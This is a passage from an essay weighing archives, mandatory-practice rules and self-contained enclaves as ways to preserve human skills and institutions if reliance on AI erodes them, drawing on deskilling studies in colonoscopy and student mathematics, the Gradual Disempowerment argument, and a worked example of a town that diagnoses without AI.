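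In a long breakdown, an archive becomes more valuable. People can read copies on paper or film, stored in several countries, without a network, and engineers trying to rebuild one would badly want them. Enclaves that farm with horses would also have useful skills, but so would many farmers outside them.

Archives of recent research may also lack the records that later readers would need to check its conclusions. In *Scholarship Will Soon Be Much Harder to Save* (2026), the historian and librarian Dan Cohen describes new scientific software in which AI agents search journals, run analyses and check one another's work. He notes that such systems give different answers to the same question, so a record of which model a researcher used does little to show how the result came about. He doubts that anyone could recreate a researcher's set of tools in fifty years, or perhaps even in five. Some of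 the software already saves its code and conversations, and Cohen wants libraries to collect plain-text records of this kind.

### Skills that people stop using

Of the four disruptions, gradual loss of skill has the most direct evidence. The best-known study, published in 2025, followed 19 doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a flexible camera. Their clinics had introduced an AI system that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, but the doctors had it only on some days. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

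The endoscopists were experienced, and each had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Lenharo (2026) in *Is AI ruining our skills?*. In comments published in The Hospitalist, the researchers said they had expected a small effect at most, and that the drop was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates.

However, the study had no comparison group of doctors who never had the AI, and the patients before and after were different people. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) also treats the result as a signal that needs confirmation.

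A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
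|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement while using AI. Between the first phase and the last, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. The trial could have missed a modest change, because three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the last phase.

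Both results may be right. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had gone back to working without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, trained doctors who lost access to AI could recover their skills without help from an enclave.

People who never learned the skill could not recover it in this way. According to 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), Simar Bajaj, a medical student, and the trauma surgeon Joseph Sakran argued in the *Guardian* that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may relearn it, but one who never learned may not. Trainees used to struggle to list the possible diagnoses, and they learned from the ones they missed. Now a chatbot can give them a nearly complete list.

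An experiment with students supports this concern. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025), about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics, some with access to GPT-4. Students with ordinary access solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 per cent lower on a later exam that they took alone. Another group used a version that gave hints and withheld the answers. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that this group solved 127 per cent more practice problems but did no better or worse on the exam than students who had practised without AI.

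The same pattern appears outside experiments. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, examined 3.2 million learning sessions on a mathematics website over ten years. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points on a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell by 26.9 per cent among college students and 31.3 per cent among high-school students, relative to time on graph problems. It hardly changed among fifth-graders.

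In supervised tests, where students could not use AI, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent. A student who once had a 70 per cent chance of answering correctly would now have about a 64 per cent chance. This estimate comes from a much smaller set of 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. In unsupervised tests the odds rose sharply, which is hard to explain unless students were using AI.

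How people use AI seems to greatly affect how well they perform without it. In the largest experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 585 adults solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that was later removed without warning. On the last three problems, those who had used the assistant solved 71 per cent and the others 77 per cent. Among those who had used it, people who had mostly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so some of this gap may reflect differences between the people.

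Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found something similar with logic puzzles, as people who reasoned more for themselves improved more. They also found that performance with AI was a poor guide to what people could do without it. A school or employer that only sees people working with AI may therefore not notice the loss of skill.

These experiments mostly cover minutes or months. Not all the evidence is negative. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies, though only six doctors took part. In the longest-running case, which does not involve AI, Lenharo describes accountants who could no longer do several routine tasks after losing an automated system they had relied on for more than a decade.

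For this kind of loss, a rule requiring continued practice is better than an enclave or an archive because it keeps far more people in practice and gives them real cases. Bajaj and Sakran propose that trainees regularly work through cases without AI, much as American regulators advise pilots to switch off the autopilot and fly by hand. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are already adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgment. The evidence on hints suggests that the rule can allow AI, as long as people attempt the work before they see the answer.

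### If human participation lapses

AI already does a good deal of some people's work. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77 per cent of business uses of its AI model Claude through the programming interface followed an automation pattern, compared with about half of uses in the chat application. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) then found a slight increase in collaborative use in both settings. According to Enterprise DNA's (2026) summary of Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), about half of some 9,700 Claude users surveyed said AI could already handle at least half of their work tasks. Claude users are not typical workers, and people may not hand over everything that AI can handle.

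*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that human participation in economies and governments may lapse. In its account, these systems have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without people. People steer them deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. But employers also need trained workers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so both have reason to educate people and consider what they want. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, much of that reason disappears. States that live on oil revenue, for example, depend less on their citizens' taxes and are often less responsive to their wishes.

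On this account, companies and governments follow their own interests, and those that insist on human work lose ground to those that don't. No AI system has to rebel or seize power. Skills can decline even before AI is able to replace them, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment." People who expect AI to take over a task have less reason to train for it, and the resulting shortage makes AI more likely to take over.

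This argument suggests that rules requiring human practice may be hard to maintain, because they give up some of what AI could produce. The more they give up, the more people gain by evading them, and a country that is alone in enforcing them may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues support limits on AI influence but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress so far has been fast enough to make that a reasonable planning assumption, although institutions may hand over authority to AI more slowly than the technology allows.

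### Communities sealed by AI

Archives and rules are weakest against cultural change. If people get most of their stories, advice and companionship from AI, they may stop reading long books, speaking a small language, praying together or settling disputes face to face. An archive can preserve the books, but it can't make people want to read them. Rules to protect these habits would put the government in charge of culture, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could weaken democratic control of the government. Enclaves are more promising here because their members want to keep these habits, and Douthat expects cultures to survive only among such people.

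People's use of chatbots shows early signs of the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations for cases where relying on AI could distort a person's view of reality or leave them with value judgments that are not authentically their own. It does not treat all deference to AI as harmful.

Buck Shlegeris thinks that AI will make the outside world more frightening and isolation much easier. He sets aside the worst outcomes and assumes that AI systems mostly do what people ask, that power stays about as widely spread as it is now, that everyone has an income without needing a job, and that no government decides how far AI may help people avoid unwelcome ideas. Even then, cheap AI labour would make it worthwhile to manipulate ordinary people with the care that swindlers now reserve for the very rich, and parents would have good reason to shield their children from this.

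Shielding children is exhausting today because parents have to check books and websites, find alternative lessons and live near families who agree with them. Shlegeris imagines AI writing thousands of good novels that fit a community's beliefs, teaching advanced calculus without mentioning evolution, and reading every message for signs of doubt. Children who leave an insular community now often lack the qualifications and contacts to earn a living, but this would matter less if nobody had to work. If medicine also made people immortal, the founders might never hand control to a younger generation.

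Shlegeris does not welcome this. Some of his friends expect that people with time and good advice would give up beliefs that fail under scrutiny. He replies that most people care more about beliefs central to their identity than about any principle for correcting them, and that they would switch to a more agreeable AI. He is not confident in this forecast, which is plausible speculation, not a finding. If he is right, the most isolated enclaves could be the least useful as backups.

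A sealed community may keep errors as well as knowledge. In Shlegeris's example, children are taught correct calculus and also that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old. Lupus of Ferrières could correct his copy of Cicero because other abbeys had copies to compare it with, but a community that filters out every other source cannot check its own texts this way.

An enclave may also depend on the AI it is meant to outlast. If AI writes the lessons, teaches them and watches the borders, the community will lose its teaching and its border security when the AI breaks down for everyone else. Whoever controls the AI could also change what the children learn. And if AI did the community's other work too, members would get little practice at doing it themselves.

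Finally, an enclave may never share what it preserves with the outside world. Shlegeris's congregation uses AI to keep its faith for centuries and has no reason to teach outsiders. To be useful later, an enclave would need regular contact with outsiders, as Qenneshre had, which would let in some of the influences it wanted to avoid.

### The argument for having many enclaves

None of this rules out enclaves that do their own work and keep some contact with outsiders. Supporters can argue that archives and rules cover only what someone has thought to list, and nobody knows which habits people will miss in a century. An enclave keeps a whole way of life, including habits its members do not realize are unusual. It also does not have to compete with AI on efficiency. A hospital director who requires unaided practice has to justify the lost efficiency every year, but people who think a practice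 is part of a good life will accept that loss without a rule.

Having many varied communities also makes it more likely that at least one keeps a practice that later proves valuable. If each community has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of twenty will is 88 per cent, provided that their outcomes are independent. They would not be independent if all the communities used the same AI provider.

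Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to value this variety even without a catastrophe. Like Hanson, they think competition between communities used to weed out the most harmful customs, a rough safeguard that required more than one culture. People who live differently can also show everyone else what has changed, so a town where children still learn to read without AI would be useful to researchers even if it were never needed as a backup.

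This is a good argument for letting many ways of life continue, but a weaker one for relying on any one of them. It also conflicts with Shlegeris's assumption that everyone will have a guaranteed income. With that income, enclaves with harmful customs may not fail, so competition would no longer remove those customs as it once did.

Enclaves also keep what serves their own values, as the monks of Vivarium and Bobbio did. The Amish are skilled farmers and carpenters, but their formal schooling ends at about fourteen, and they go to outside doctors and hospitals. Their communities would be very valuable to a future historian, but nobody could restore surgery from them. If outsiders want an enclave to keep something its members don't need, they will probably have to pay for it or persuade someone to found a different enclave.

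### Control by AI systems or a few people

If AI systems, or a few people who control them, came to run the economy and the government, everyone else would lose the power to change how they lived. They might also lose the experience of running courts, councils and elections. An archive, preferably with copies in several countries, could preserve a democracy's laws but not the power to enforce them. A rule requiring human officials would last only as long as those in control wanted it.

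Enclaves would be in a similar position. Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder version of this future to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures have little influence on the states around them. In the harsher version, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy, so a farming community could not survive without protection.

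England's monasteries show how quickly toleration can end. In 1536 Parliament closed religious houses with incomes below £200 a year, saying they were badly run but praising the discipline of the larger ones. Royal agents still pressed the abbots of the larger houses to surrender, and the last abbey closed in spring 1540. The Crown took the land. In 1549 the reformer John Bale complained that people who bought the monks' books had used the pages to scour candlesticks and wrap soap. Some books survived because collectors such as Matthew Parker, an archbishop of Canterbury, later wanted them, partly as evidence about the early English Church.

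The monasteries depended on permission even though they were rich, respected and centuries old, and modern enclaves do too. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to keep their children out of high school, but a later court could decide differently. Communities under several governments would be safer than the same number under one, unless a single power came to dominate them all. No backup could be relied on if that happened, so people would have to prevent it.

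### A community that diagnoses without AI

Suppose a town of 10,000 people decides to preserve the skill of unaided medical diagnosis. It has ten doctors, and each resident brings them three new complaints a year, which makes 30,000 cases a year, or 3,000 per doctor. A doctor works for thirty years, so one retires every three years on average. Training takes five years and a third of apprentices don't finish, so the town needs a new apprentice every two years and will usually have two or three in training at once. If each apprentice works through 2,000 supervised cases a year, the town has more than enough cases.

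These are assumed numbers, but they show where the plan works and where it fails. Common illnesses are easy to keep practising. Rare ones are not, even if the ten doctors share the cases equally:

| New cases per year | In the town | For one doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 people | 100 a year | one every five weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 a year | one a year |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 a year | one in ten years |
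| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in ten years | one in a hundred years |

A doctor would have only about a one in four chance of ever seeing a disease in the last row. Reading breast scans would also be hard to teach. In a large Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, radiologists reading scans without AI found 5 cancers per 1,000 women. If the town screens 1,000 women a year, an apprentice who needs to see 100 cancers will take twenty years.

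Colonoscopy is more manageable. Pedersen and colleagues cite training thresholds from 140 to 539 examinations, which would take an apprentice performing 100 a year about one and a half to five and a half years. For anything rarer, the town would need old case records with known outcomes, or an outside hospital that accepts its apprentices. It would also need scanners and laboratory supplies from outside, unless "unaided" means without those too.

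Patients would be harmed most. Sánchez cites an estimate that about 5 per cent of American adults experience an outpatient diagnostic error each year, which would be about 380 people in a town with 7,500 adults. If a town that size went without AI that could prevent half of these errors, about 190 people a year would experience an avoidable one.

The size of the real benefit is uncertain. In one randomized trial, doctors scored 74 per cent on written cases without GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. Far stronger models have come out since GPT-4's release in 2023, so the harm from refusing AI is likely to grow. The town could reduce this harm by having doctors commit to a diagnosis in writing and then check it with AI before treatment. Doctors would keep practising diagnosis and learn quickly from their mistakes, although they may try less hard if they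 expect AI to correct them.

Suppose a country of ten million people loses its AI and needs 10,000 doctors who can work without it. Each remaining doctor trains two apprentices at a time for five years, and each new doctor then does the same. Ignoring retirements, the number of doctors triples every five years.

| Doctors who still have the skill | Possible source | Years to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
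| 10 | One enclave | 35 |
| 100 | Ten enclaves | 25 |
| 1,000 | A rule covering one doctor in ten | 15 |
| 10,000 | A rule covering every doctor | 0 |

The country may never need these backups. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He says that fifteen or twenty years later, they no longer need to. Unaided diagnosis could become unnecessary in the same way if AI stays reliable and available.

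If it does not, a rule covering ordinary doctors would restore care much sooner than an enclave could. The town's ten doctors would matter most if the rule had lapsed years earlier. The country would then have to wait decades for enough doctors, but it would not have to relearn how to train them.
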